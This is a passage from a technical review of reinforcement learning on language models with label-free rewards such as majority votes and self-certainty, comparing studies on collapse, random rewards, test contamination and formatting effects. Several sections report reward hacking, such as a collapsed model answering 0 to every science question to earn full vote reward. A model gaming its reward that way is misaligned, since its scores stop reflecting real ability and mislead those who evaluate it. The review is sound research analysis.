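On DAPO, where one pass takes 1,087 updates at 16 problems per update, accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice, so overfitting to repeated problems does not explain the decline. On MATH, where a pass takes 750 updates, the same collapse appeared only after more than two passes. The favourable comparison on MATH therefore held for a long time by the standards of this literature. Shafayat and colleagues describe DAPO as the more challenging set. Harder problems produce more wrong majority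 answers, which could explain the earlier failure, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

### Five rewards on one model

He et al. provide the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k using GRPO with no KL penalty. Each update used eight responses to each of 64 problems, so one pass through the data took about 270 updates. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in the run, rewards from majority votes matched or beat rewards from correct answers on all three tests. Accuracy later fell while agreement among the responses kept rising.

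To follow the change, they recorded two quantities that require the withheld answer key. *Label accuracy* is the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of responses that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the key. For example, if five of eight responses give the number of divisors of 36 as 8, two give 12 and one correctly gives 9, the majority label is wrong. Only the two responses of 12 receive the same reward, 0, from the vote as they would from the key, so reward accuracy is 25%. If all eight responses gave the same wrong answer, reward accuracy would be zero. A reward accuracy near zero across the whole training set therefore means that the responses to almost every problem agree almost completely and are wrong.

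The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Accuracy fell slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, and neither run collapsed within one pass.
- **Shortening.** Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced confident answers that were too brief.
- **Repetition.** Average entropy and mean log-probability led the model to fill its responses with repeated text.

Mean log-probability is called "trajectory-level entropy" in this comparison. Training on it produced repetitive output, which is further evidence that dividing by length replaces one bias with another.

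Self-certainty looks safest in this comparison partly because it changed the model least. Training with it stayed stable with any number of responses per problem, but accuracy barely improved. Majority voting improved accuracy more but was riskier. Because a reward that had no effect would also be stable, ranking these rewards by stability alone would be misleading.

### What the choice of settings can delay

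He and colleagues then varied four settings, one at a time, to find out whether better tuning could prevent the decline. For majority voting, the results were:

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values made the labels unstable; 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak |
| Responses per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 updates with 32 and within 220 with 16; no collapse in one pass with 4 or 8 |
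| Problems per gradient step | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 rounds of sampling with 1; most stable with 64 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 updates and made training more erratic |

(A higher temperature makes sampling more random.)

The effect of group size is surprising, because more votes should make the label more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that larger groups also strengthen the push towards the majority answer, but their formula for a full update does not contain the group size. A better explanation may be that GRPO does not update the model on groups whose answers all agree. When the model gives its favourite answer 93% of the time, 56% of groups of eight are unanimous but only 10% of groups of 32. Small groups therefore happen to limit how far training pushes the model towards answers it already gives nearly every time, and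 larger groups weaken that limit. Training on confidence scores has no such limit to weaken, which may be why doubling the group size helped in Zhao and colleagues' short run.

He and colleagues sample responses to 64 problems at a time. If the software takes one gradient step per problem, it takes 64 steps before it samples again, and the later steps use responses from an earlier version of the model. The researchers blame the collapse on this mismatch, but the model may have collapsed in so few rounds largely because it had already taken so many steps. Twenty rounds of 64 steps are 1,280 gradient steps, and their most stable run collapsed after roughly 1,000.

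Larger groups and smaller gradient steps hastened collapse under average entropy, mean log-probability and whole-response probability, while a temperature of 1.2 delayed it. Self-certainty was again the exception. It was robust to changes in group and step size, but at a temperature of 1.2 the model's predictions stayed spread out and it was less accurate. A KL penalty prevented collapse only with self-certainty.

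He and colleagues also combined all the settings that had helped majority voting in one longer run, which collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that eventual collapse is probably a basic limit of internal rewards and cannot be engineered away. The long run used only one small model and one reward, so the evidence for a strong version of this claim is weaker than the size of the sweep suggests. In a separate comparison of starting models, a 1.5B model that had already trained on worked reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. It might also have collapsed in a longer run, but that is still only a prediction.

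### Science questions and other small models

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) extends the comparison to science and to models with less mathematical training. The researchers trained on 1,024 problems, usually for 496 updates, so each problem came up about 31 times. For majority voting, they chose each label from 16 responses and used eight of those responses in the update. They had used the answer key to remove any problem the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts. This should have helped the internal rewards, because a problem the model never solves can only produce a wrong label.

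Even so, rewards based on correct answers were far more dependable. Under majority voting, only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, and it did so on both maths and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths with either internal reward, even as the reward kept rising. Self-certainty failed in every setting, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed under it after about 200 updates.

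That last result conflicts with the findings of He and colleagues, for whom self-certainty was the most robust of five rewards, and of Zhao and colleagues, whose 3B model stayed near its peak for two passes. The length of training cannot fully explain the conflict, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on about 102,000 responses at 200 updates, close to the 104,000 in Zhao and colleagues' two passes. However, it had trained on each problem about 12 times, compared with twice for the 3B model. This repetition may explain the conflict, but the models, length limits and learning rates also differed, and no experiment has separated these factors.

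Qwen2.5-3B, trained with majority voting on science questions, improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 updates. Two of its responses from update 846 show the failure. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly works out 0.2 moles and multiplies by 342 g per mole to get 68.4 g, but then gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel under a constant torque and friction. The model derives the correct formula and again answers 0. Every response in each group gave the same answer, so all of them earned the full reward.

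In Shafayat and colleagues' run, collapse had also destroyed the reasoning. In the sucrose run, the model could evidently still solve the problems, and training had changed only what it wrote at the end. This run may have been at an earlier stage of the same process, or it may have settled there, since voting produces no update when a group's answers are unanimous. For the same reason, voting cannot undo the damage. Only the KL penalty still affects training, and its weight was again 0.001.

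For comparison, the same study tested wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training, replacing part of an answer key for 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. On maths and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama's accuracy suffered when half were wrong, although its training reward rose almost as fast as it did with a clean key, so it was fitting the wrong answers easily.

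A large share of wrong labels is therefore not enough to make training collapse. Part of the difference must come from the correct labels that remained, which kept rewarding correct answers. But a fixed answer key also blocks the easiest way to get reward without solving the problems. Even a wrong key has different answers to different questions, so a model that answered 0 every time would get very little reward. Under majority voting, that model would get full reward, because the label is whatever answer the model gives most often.

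Training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on long worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems, keeping only solutions that ended in the correct answer. Reinforcement learning with rewards from majority voting then raised its accuracy. Fine-tuning on short solutions to the same problems, which left out the reasoning, did not produce this benefit. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning made the gains larger. The researchers link the improvement to *reasoning faithfulness*, meaning how often the steps in a response actually support its answer. The result helps explain why majority voting works with some models, but selecting the solutions for fine-tuning still required an answer key.

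### Why short and long runs disagree

The studies report length in updates, which can hide large differences in the amount of training. Multiplying the number of updates by the number of responses in each gives a rough common scale:

| Run | Updates | Responses used in training | Result without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 3B, self-certainty | 58 | 52,000 | Close to gold rewards |
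| Zhao and colleagues, 7B and 14B, self-certainty | 117 | 105,000 | Level with gold rewards |
| Shafayat and colleagues, votes on DAPO | 400–600 | 205,000–307,000 | Peak, followed by collapse |
| He and colleagues, votes, most stable settings | about 1,000 | 512,000 | Collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues, votes on MATH | over 1,500 | over 768,000 | Collapse after a long period near gold rewards |

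The favourable runs ended before the others began to fail. The DAPO run would also have matched training with gold rewards if it had been stopped at 100 updates. The early results of all these experiments are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about what they imply for longer training. Reporting only a run's best checkpoint can also hide a later decline.

A comparison of training sets by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on four collections of problems, for one pass each. Accuracy was still steady or rising at the end of the runs on about 8,000 and 17,000 problems, but the model showed clear reward hacking in the runs on 40,000 and 56,000. At 64 problems per update, the four runs lasted about 125, 270, 625 and 875 updates. The larger collections therefore also meant longer runs, and run length alone could explain the difference.

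GRPO's treatment of unanimous groups may explain why runs without labels can improve at first and then decline. Early on, many updates come from problems that the model usually gets right but answers inconsistently, and voting makes it more reliable on them. As its answers to these problems become unanimous, they stop producing updates. More of the remaining updates then come from problems that still divide the model, where the winning answer is more likely to be wrong. Gold rewards also stop producing updates on problems the model has mastered, but the remaining updates still favour correct answers. The four studies do not test this account directly, but it fits the order of events, in which benefits come early and label accuracy falls later.

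The number of updates a model can train on votes before its rewards become unreliable varies by model. He and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had lost almost all its reward accuracy after 40 updates, well within the length of a "short" run, while Qwen2.5-1.5B took about 200. Across the seven models they tested, those that stayed accurate for longer also gained more from ordinary training on gold rewards. They propose choosing which model to train on gold rewards by first running each on votes until its reward accuracy falls below 1%. They describe this test as needing no labels, but their measure of reward accuracy compares each reward with the answer key.

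### How far the results extend to larger models

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues left models with hundreds of billions of parameters to future work, citing limited computing resources. Their method did slightly worse than training with rewards based on correct answers at 3B, and slightly better at 14B. A larger model's majority answer is correct more often, and its confidence may be better calibrated, so its internal rewards would probably be more reliable at the start of training.

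He et al. found the opposite trend when they measured how long training stayed stable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than the 4B version, and a 3B model derived from Llama outlasted its 8B counterpart by about 40 updates. They suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to errors in its rewards. Two pairs of models are only weak evidence, however. Both trends could be real if larger models gain more at first and then collapse sooner. The 14B runs can't settle this because they ended after 117 updates, and majority voting was still working well for Qwen3-1.7B-Base at that point.

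## Control experiments on where the early gains come from

Most training runs on internal rewards improve test scores at first. The model may be reasoning better, but its score can also rise because it starts putting its answer where the grader checks for it, finishing within the length limit, or recalling test problems from its pre-training data. None of these three changes requires an accurate reward. To tell the causes apart, researchers have trained models on random rewards, tested models on problems they cannot have seen, and counted which kinds of response changed.

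### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them useless by design. One was random, one went to any response in the required format, and one went to responses that matched a wrong answer. The table shows the gains on MATH500.

| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
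| Majority votes | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards, and gold rewards only 7.7 more. Random rewards therefore produced about four fifths of the gain from voting, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. This is easy to miss when majority votes are compared only with gold rewards, because those two results are close.

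The same useless rewards often brought no gain on Llama 3 or on OLMo 2, an open model series from the Allen Institute for AI. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and saw the same contrast. Random and wrong rewards clearly raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, barely changed the score of its instruction-tuned version, and eventually lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

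Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a Python-style program and works out the output without running the code. Qwen2.5-Math models did this in 65% of responses before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with useless rewards. These models are more accurate when they use code reasoning, so anything that makes it more common can raise their scores.

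Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because clipping in GRPO introduces a bias. With random rewards, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping, the changes to its probability should cancel on average. With ε at 0.2, clipping blocks further increases for a token that started at 0.5 once its probability is above 0.6, and further decreases once it is below 0.4. The remaining updates move it back toward 0.5. For a token that started at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks increases, but it still blocks decreases below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely. The bias can only arise if training makes several updates from the same responses.

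Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) confirms that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but finds that lower entropy is not enough to raise accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, lists clipping, leaked test problems and the general strength of the model as competing explanations. The case for model strength is that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal and that gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. The review calls the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

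*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens, kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, and assigned rewards by coin toss. After 500 updates, a checkpoint of OLMo 2 had gone from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different outcome. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards, even without real training problems. But the instruction also told the model how to lay out its final answer, so better formatting could account for part of the rise.

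A random-reward run is an easy control to run, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends it as a routine diagnostic. If an internal reward does no better than random rewards on the same model and test, the gain is no evidence that the internal reward was informative. However, the control can't show that the two runs improved in the same way, and its result applies only to that model and test. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty raised one Llama model's score by 4.0 points and one OLMo 2 model's by 7.0, close to the gains from gold rewards. Those results are harder to dismiss than the ones on Qwen, but measuring how much of the gain came from self-certainty would require random-reward runs on the same two models.

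### Test problems in the pre-training data

Wu and colleagues argue that the gains on Qwen come mainly from memory. They cut test problems off partway and had models continue the text. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word (about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

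| Exact completions (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the same truncated MATH500 problems, but only 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer set. This is strong evidence that many of the MATH500 problems were in Qwen's pre-training data, but weaker evidence that random rewards work by making the model recall memorized answers.

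To test that claim, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300, in separate runs for problems of five and ten steps. Exact answers were rare, so the reward based on the correct answer gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model's average score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most marginal gains, which were smaller on ten-step problems than on five-step ones. Rewarding incorrect answers quickly ruined performance.

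Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems, not mathematical strength, explain the gains on MATH500, but their control changed the kind of problem as well as the model's exposure to it. The control used arithmetic with long decimals, which depends on exact calculation, so a habit such as code reasoning may help little there even if it helps with school competition problems. New problems in the style of MATH500 would be a cleaner test. AIME 2025 comes closer, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from useless rewards largely vanished on it. But AIME 2025 is much harder than MATH500 and has only 30 problems.

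In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. respond to the concern about contamination. They trained on DeepScaleR, a collection whose sources don't appear in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and they point out that Wu and colleagues found leaks only in test sets. However, a model trained on clean problems can still recall answers to a leaked test. DeepScaleR also draws on AMC and AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many problems from both contests, so a contest's absence from the published list is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen its problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports Wu and colleagues' position and starts from the hypothesis that training on useless rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

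Contamination can inflate the gains from internal rewards even if it does not fully explain the random-reward result. A memorised answer tends to be both likely and correct, which is when rewarding confidence or agreement works best. The MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5 models therefore probably overstate how well the same training would work on new problems.

### Untrained models that score too low

A gain also depends on the score it starts from. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* cites a 2025 critique in which Chandak and colleagues argue that underreported baselines may inflate the apparent benefits of reinforcement learning. For example, Wu and colleagues found that the chat template many experiments wrap around each question sharply lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models, which were not trained on such templates. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as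 high on MATH500 before reinforcement learning as it did with the template after training on random rewards. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the template.

A better prompt can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. This 24.4-point gain is larger than the gain from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' runs. The paper also reports that up to about 20% of this model's responses to MATH500 were repetitive, and up to about 40% for the 1.5B version, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qwen's maths models therefore had an unusually large and easily fixed problem before training. Reinforcement learning on the single example still did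 better than any of the prompts, so fixing the format does not explain the whole gain.

Early gains also depend little on the training problems, even with gold rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight maths problems, and the model had gained 32.1 points on MATH500 by the time its training reward levelled off. At the same update, a run on 2,048 problems had done no better on the maths tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH500 from training on eight graph puzzles. Eight such puzzles can't teach much school mathematics, so most of that gain must come from ability the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points from eight maths problems.

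These comparisons suggest a stricter standard, in which a trained model has to beat the untrained model under the best available prompt. If it doesn't, training may still be useful because it saves the user from finding that prompt, but the result is not evidence of better reasoning.

### The first twenty updates

Zhang and colleagues studied what changes when a model trains on its own confidence. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight responses to each of 128 problems per update, and rewarded self-certainty, average entropy or mean log-probability in separate runs. The table gives MATH500 accuracy for some of these runs.

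| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
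| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, performance generally improves for about 20 updates and then declines. This pattern holds for Qwen2.5-3B and for the self-certainty run on Qwen3-1.7B. But with entropy as the reward, the two Qwen3 models peaked at 40 and 60 updates, and the maths-specialised model was still improving under self-certainty at 80. Qwen2.5-3B was the most fragile, collapsing within 20 updates with mean log-probability as the reward and within 40 with entropy.

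The self-certainty result for Qwen2.5-3B is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same model on the same problems with the same reward and almost the same group size. Their model scored 61.2% on MATH500 after 58 updates, compared with 49.6% after 60 updates here. They lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, which may explain some of the difference.

To find the source of the early gain, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

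| Responses | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |

The grader counts only the first row, which rose by 28 in the first 20 updates. But the total number of right answers, in either format, fell from 291 to 289. On this count, formatting explains the whole early gain. By update 40, the total had dropped to 261. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) The score was then almost back at its starting level, but the model solved 30 fewer problems than at the start. Because these are totals, the model may have learned to solve some problems while losing others.

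Part of the formatting problem was length. Zhang and colleagues capped MATH500 responses at 3,072 tokens, and untrained Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer but reached the cap before stating it. One problem asks for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, and confirmed it by substituting 1 and −1, but then kept reconsidering whether to write it as 3 − 13x until it ran out of tokens. After 40 updates on entropy, the model gave the correct answer in a short solution. After 80, it added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x incorrectly, getting −5x instead of −13x, and gave the wrong remainder without checking it.

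A longer limit would have given the untrained model credit for the first of these responses. The AIME 2025 results support this, because the limit there was 20,480 tokens. After 20 updates on entropy, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 13.3 points on MATH500 and nothing on AIME 2025. The 4B model improved on AIME 2025 from 50.0% to 61.5%, but by update 80 it had dropped to 30.8%. AIME 2025 has few problems, so a change of this size amounts to a handful of answers.

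Zhang and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by the declining use of 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "check", "maybe" and "alternatively". The model's predictions are often uncertain where these words occur, so rewarding confidence makes the words less frequent. This helps at first because the model second-guesses correct answers less often, but later it also catches fewer mistakes. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 updates, and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B.

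The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of these words fell only from 0.053 to 0.044, with no net drop after update 20, yet accuracy on MATH500 kept falling. Qwen2.5-3B hardly used these words even before training. Something else, such as a general narrowing of the model's predictions, could cause both the loss of these words and the decline in accuracy. A more direct test would put the words back into a trained model's responses and measure whether accuracy recovers.

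### Instruction-tuned and merged models

If early gains come mostly from formatting, a model that already follows instructions should gain little. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the start. With self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 updates and to 49.6% after 80. On GSM8K it fell from 86.0% to 74.5%. The entropy and mean log-probability rewards did no better, and both of those runs collapsed by update 80.

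Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, which is lower in the instruction-tuned model. They tested this by blending the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

θ_merged = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

With r = 0.1, for example, each parameter is 10% of the instruction-tuned value plus 90% of the base value. They then trained each blend on self-certainty:

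| Share of instruction-tuned model (r) | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.2 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The pattern fits the claim that more entropy leaves more room for improvement. But blending in the instruction-tuned model also changes how well the model follows the answer format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of formatting. The sharp change between 0.489 and 0.436 would also be surprising if entropy were the only cause. Varying entropy alone, or grading answers regardless of format, would separate the two effects.

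The distinction between base and tuned models is also not entirely clear in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues treat Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, whereas He and colleagues use that name for the instruction-tuned version and call the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The long, self-questioning responses that Zhang and colleagues print would also be unusual for a pure base model. If their Qwen3-1.7B had already been tuned, its gains would be evidence against the rule that tuned models don't benefit.

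### How long different models stay accurate

He and colleagues trained a base model and a fine-tuned model from each of two families on DAPO-17k, using majority votes as the reward. In each family, the fine-tuned model trained longer without collapsing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has additional training on worked reasoning, never collapsed, unlike plain Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, first improved and then collapsed, but later than the base model.

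From this they developed a measure called the *Model Collapse Step*, the first update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. The idea is that a model whose most common answers are usually right can train on its own votes for longer before the rewards become useless. He and colleagues measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, taking one gradient step per problem to speed up collapse. The values were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195.

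Models that collapsed later also improved more on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with gold rewards. The collapse step tracked these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, where *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Pass@k is also of little use for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the right option. When He and colleagues varied the number of responses per problem and problems per gradient step, the collapse steps changed but the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

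The correlation is based on seven models in two clusters, three that collapsed by update 22 and four that lasted beyond 110. It may mostly reflect the difference between the clusters, which would make the measure less useful for choosing between two similar models. Memorised problems could also strengthen the correlation. If a model has seen many contest problems, its votes on similar training problems are more likely to be right. Training may also more easily bring out such a model's memorised answers on AIME 2024, the test on which Wu and colleagues found leaks in Qwen models.

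Training seven models for one pass with gold rewards takes up to 6.66 billion tokens, at about 17,000 problems, eight responses per problem, and 7,000 tokens per response. The seven collapse runs took 662 updates in total, which at 32 problems per update is up to 1.19 billion tokens, or 5.6 times fewer. If each update used 64 problems, as in He and colleagues' main runs, the collapse runs would take 2.8 times fewer tokens.

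### Why high entropy comes with both early gains and early collapse

Zhang et al. found that models with high initial entropy gain the most from confidence rewards. He et al. object that the base models in their comparison started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but had less accurate rewards and collapsed sooner. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and can't predict whether a model will train well.

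The two findings are compatible because the first is about how much a model improves on its starting score and the second is about how long its rewards stay accurate. Suppose a base model's most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 problems, but its average accuracy is only 35% because its responses vary widely and are often badly formatted. A fine-tuned version's most common answer is correct on 75 problems, and its average accuracy is already 72%. If training only made each model always give its most common answer in the right format, the base model would gain 25 points and the fine-tuned one three. But 40% of the base model's majority labels would be wrong, compared with 25% for the fine-tuned model. The base model therefore has more to gain at first, but also more wrong labels that could do damage later.

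A model with high entropy has room for sharpening, but its favoured answers may be wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B seems to have had both high entropy and favoured answers that were often right. Its accuracy on GSM8K was only 26.5% before training, largely because of how it responded rather than a lack of ability. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised accuracy to 74.2% after 20 updates and 77.9% after 80, with no decline.

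This account does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the start, even though both of He and colleagues' fine-tuned models lasted longer than their base versions. The reward may be part of the reason. He and colleagues used votes, which produce no update when a group is unanimous, while Zhang and colleagues used confidence scores, which keep changing a model that is already confident. Neither comparison included both kinds of reward, so the cause could equally be how the models were fine-tuned.

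## Whether wrong answers become fixed on individual problems

Average scores can hide wrong answers becoming fixed, so a more direct test is to follow the same problem through training and record which answer becomes more probable. He and colleagues did this for single problems, then for a small set on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong.

### Twenty-five problems, each trained alone

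He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each one for 100 epochs. Each epoch was one round of eight responses to the problem. They used mean log-probability, a measure of confidence, as the reward and REINFORCE as the algorithm, so the experiment does not test majority voting or GRPO.

Training changed whether the model's answer under greedy decoding was correct in only three of the 25 cases. On problems 76 and 131 a wrong answer became right, and on problem 420 a right answer became wrong. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference. Confidence also rose on the three problems where correctness changed.

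The 22 cases include problems the model got right from the start, so not all of them are entrenched errors. Problems 222 and 422 are clear examples of entrenchment, since the model began with a wrong answer and grew more confident in it. The sample is also small. With three flips in 25, a 95% confidence interval for the true flip rate runs from about 3% to 31%.

In each round, He and colleagues also recorded whether the response with the highest reward was correct. This response has the largest advantage of the eight, so the update pushes the model hardest towards it. On the problems where the greedy answer stayed right, the highest-reward response was correct throughout. On problems 222 and 422, it was almost always wrong. On the two problems where the greedy answer went from wrong to right, it was usually correct, even while the greedy answer was still wrong. On problem 420, it alternated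 between right and wrong, and the model gradually lost the right answer.

The two corrections may still be consistent with sharpening, because greedy decoding does not always find the response with the highest mean log-probability. If a correct solution already ranked highest by that measure, training made an already likely response more likely, even though the greedy answer was different. When the two responses differ, the reward determines which one training strengthens.

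The highest-reward response is less useful as a predictor than these cases suggest. He and colleagues tracked it during training, so its correctness is partly a result of training. Once a wrong answer has become fixed, all eight responses are wrong, including the one with the highest reward. A fair test would use only responses sampled before the first update.

Research from March 2026 found that self-reward also strengthens whichever safe or unsafe behaviour was already dominant in a model.

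### Wrong training answers and right test answers

In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues tested whether reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem harms the model's performance on others. They chose six MATH500 problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately, again for 100 epochs. They then checked the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set. Both answers went from wrong to right, even though the model was learning from wrong answers throughout.

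The two test problems were numbers 76 and 131, which had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model was evidently close to solving them already, so choosing them made a positive result more likely. Better formatting could also explain the corrected answers. The experiment still shows that an update can strengthen an error on one problem and help with another.

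### Thirty-two problems with wrong majorities

The next experiment used majority voting and a training set that should have been close to the worst case. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in DAPO-17k and looked for problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 of these problems, taking a new vote among eight responses at each update.

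A majority vote among eight responses sometimes differs from one among 64, and in a few early updates one or two of the 32 majority answers were correct. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers were correct, while agreement among the responses kept rising. Yet the model did not collapse, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up.

The training problems show an almost pure case of entrenchment. The model's most common answers to them were wrong at the start, and it became more consistent in giving those answers. The few initial correct votes did not grow into correct majorities. The result shows that a model can entrench its errors without getting worse overall. The errors did not spread to other problems, and whatever else the model learned helped it on the two tests.

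The size of the benefit is uncertain because both tests are small and Qwen models can also improve under random rewards. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much of the gain came from the votes. The selection rule selects problems where the model confidently disagrees with the answer key, so it may also have included some problems where the key is wrong.

The small training set seems to have mattered more than the wrong labels. Runs of 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO-17k collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. He et al. suggest that with so few problems the model overfits to each one locally and its general behaviour hardly changes. As evidence, they report that after 600 updates the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512.

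These numbers may also arise because GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group agree. Each update covered all 32 problems, so the model saw every problem 600 times and its answers quickly came to agree. Training on a small set may stay harmless partly because it soon stops changing the model, and by then the model has settled on its wrong answers.

### Correct answers that disappear

Counting flips in the greedy answer understates what a model can lose. Suppose a model answers eight to the question about the divisors of 36 in 60% of its responses and gives the correct answer, nine, in the other 40%. If training removes nine completely, the greedy answer is wrong both before and after, so the count misses the loss. But a user who sampled several responses could have seen the correct answer before training and can't afterwards.

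In the run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, the average majority-vote reward limits how many responses could still be correct. When the majority answer is wrong on every problem, every correct response is outside the majority, so the share of correct responses can be at most one minus the average reward. At an average reward of 0.95, for example, at most 5% of responses could still be correct.

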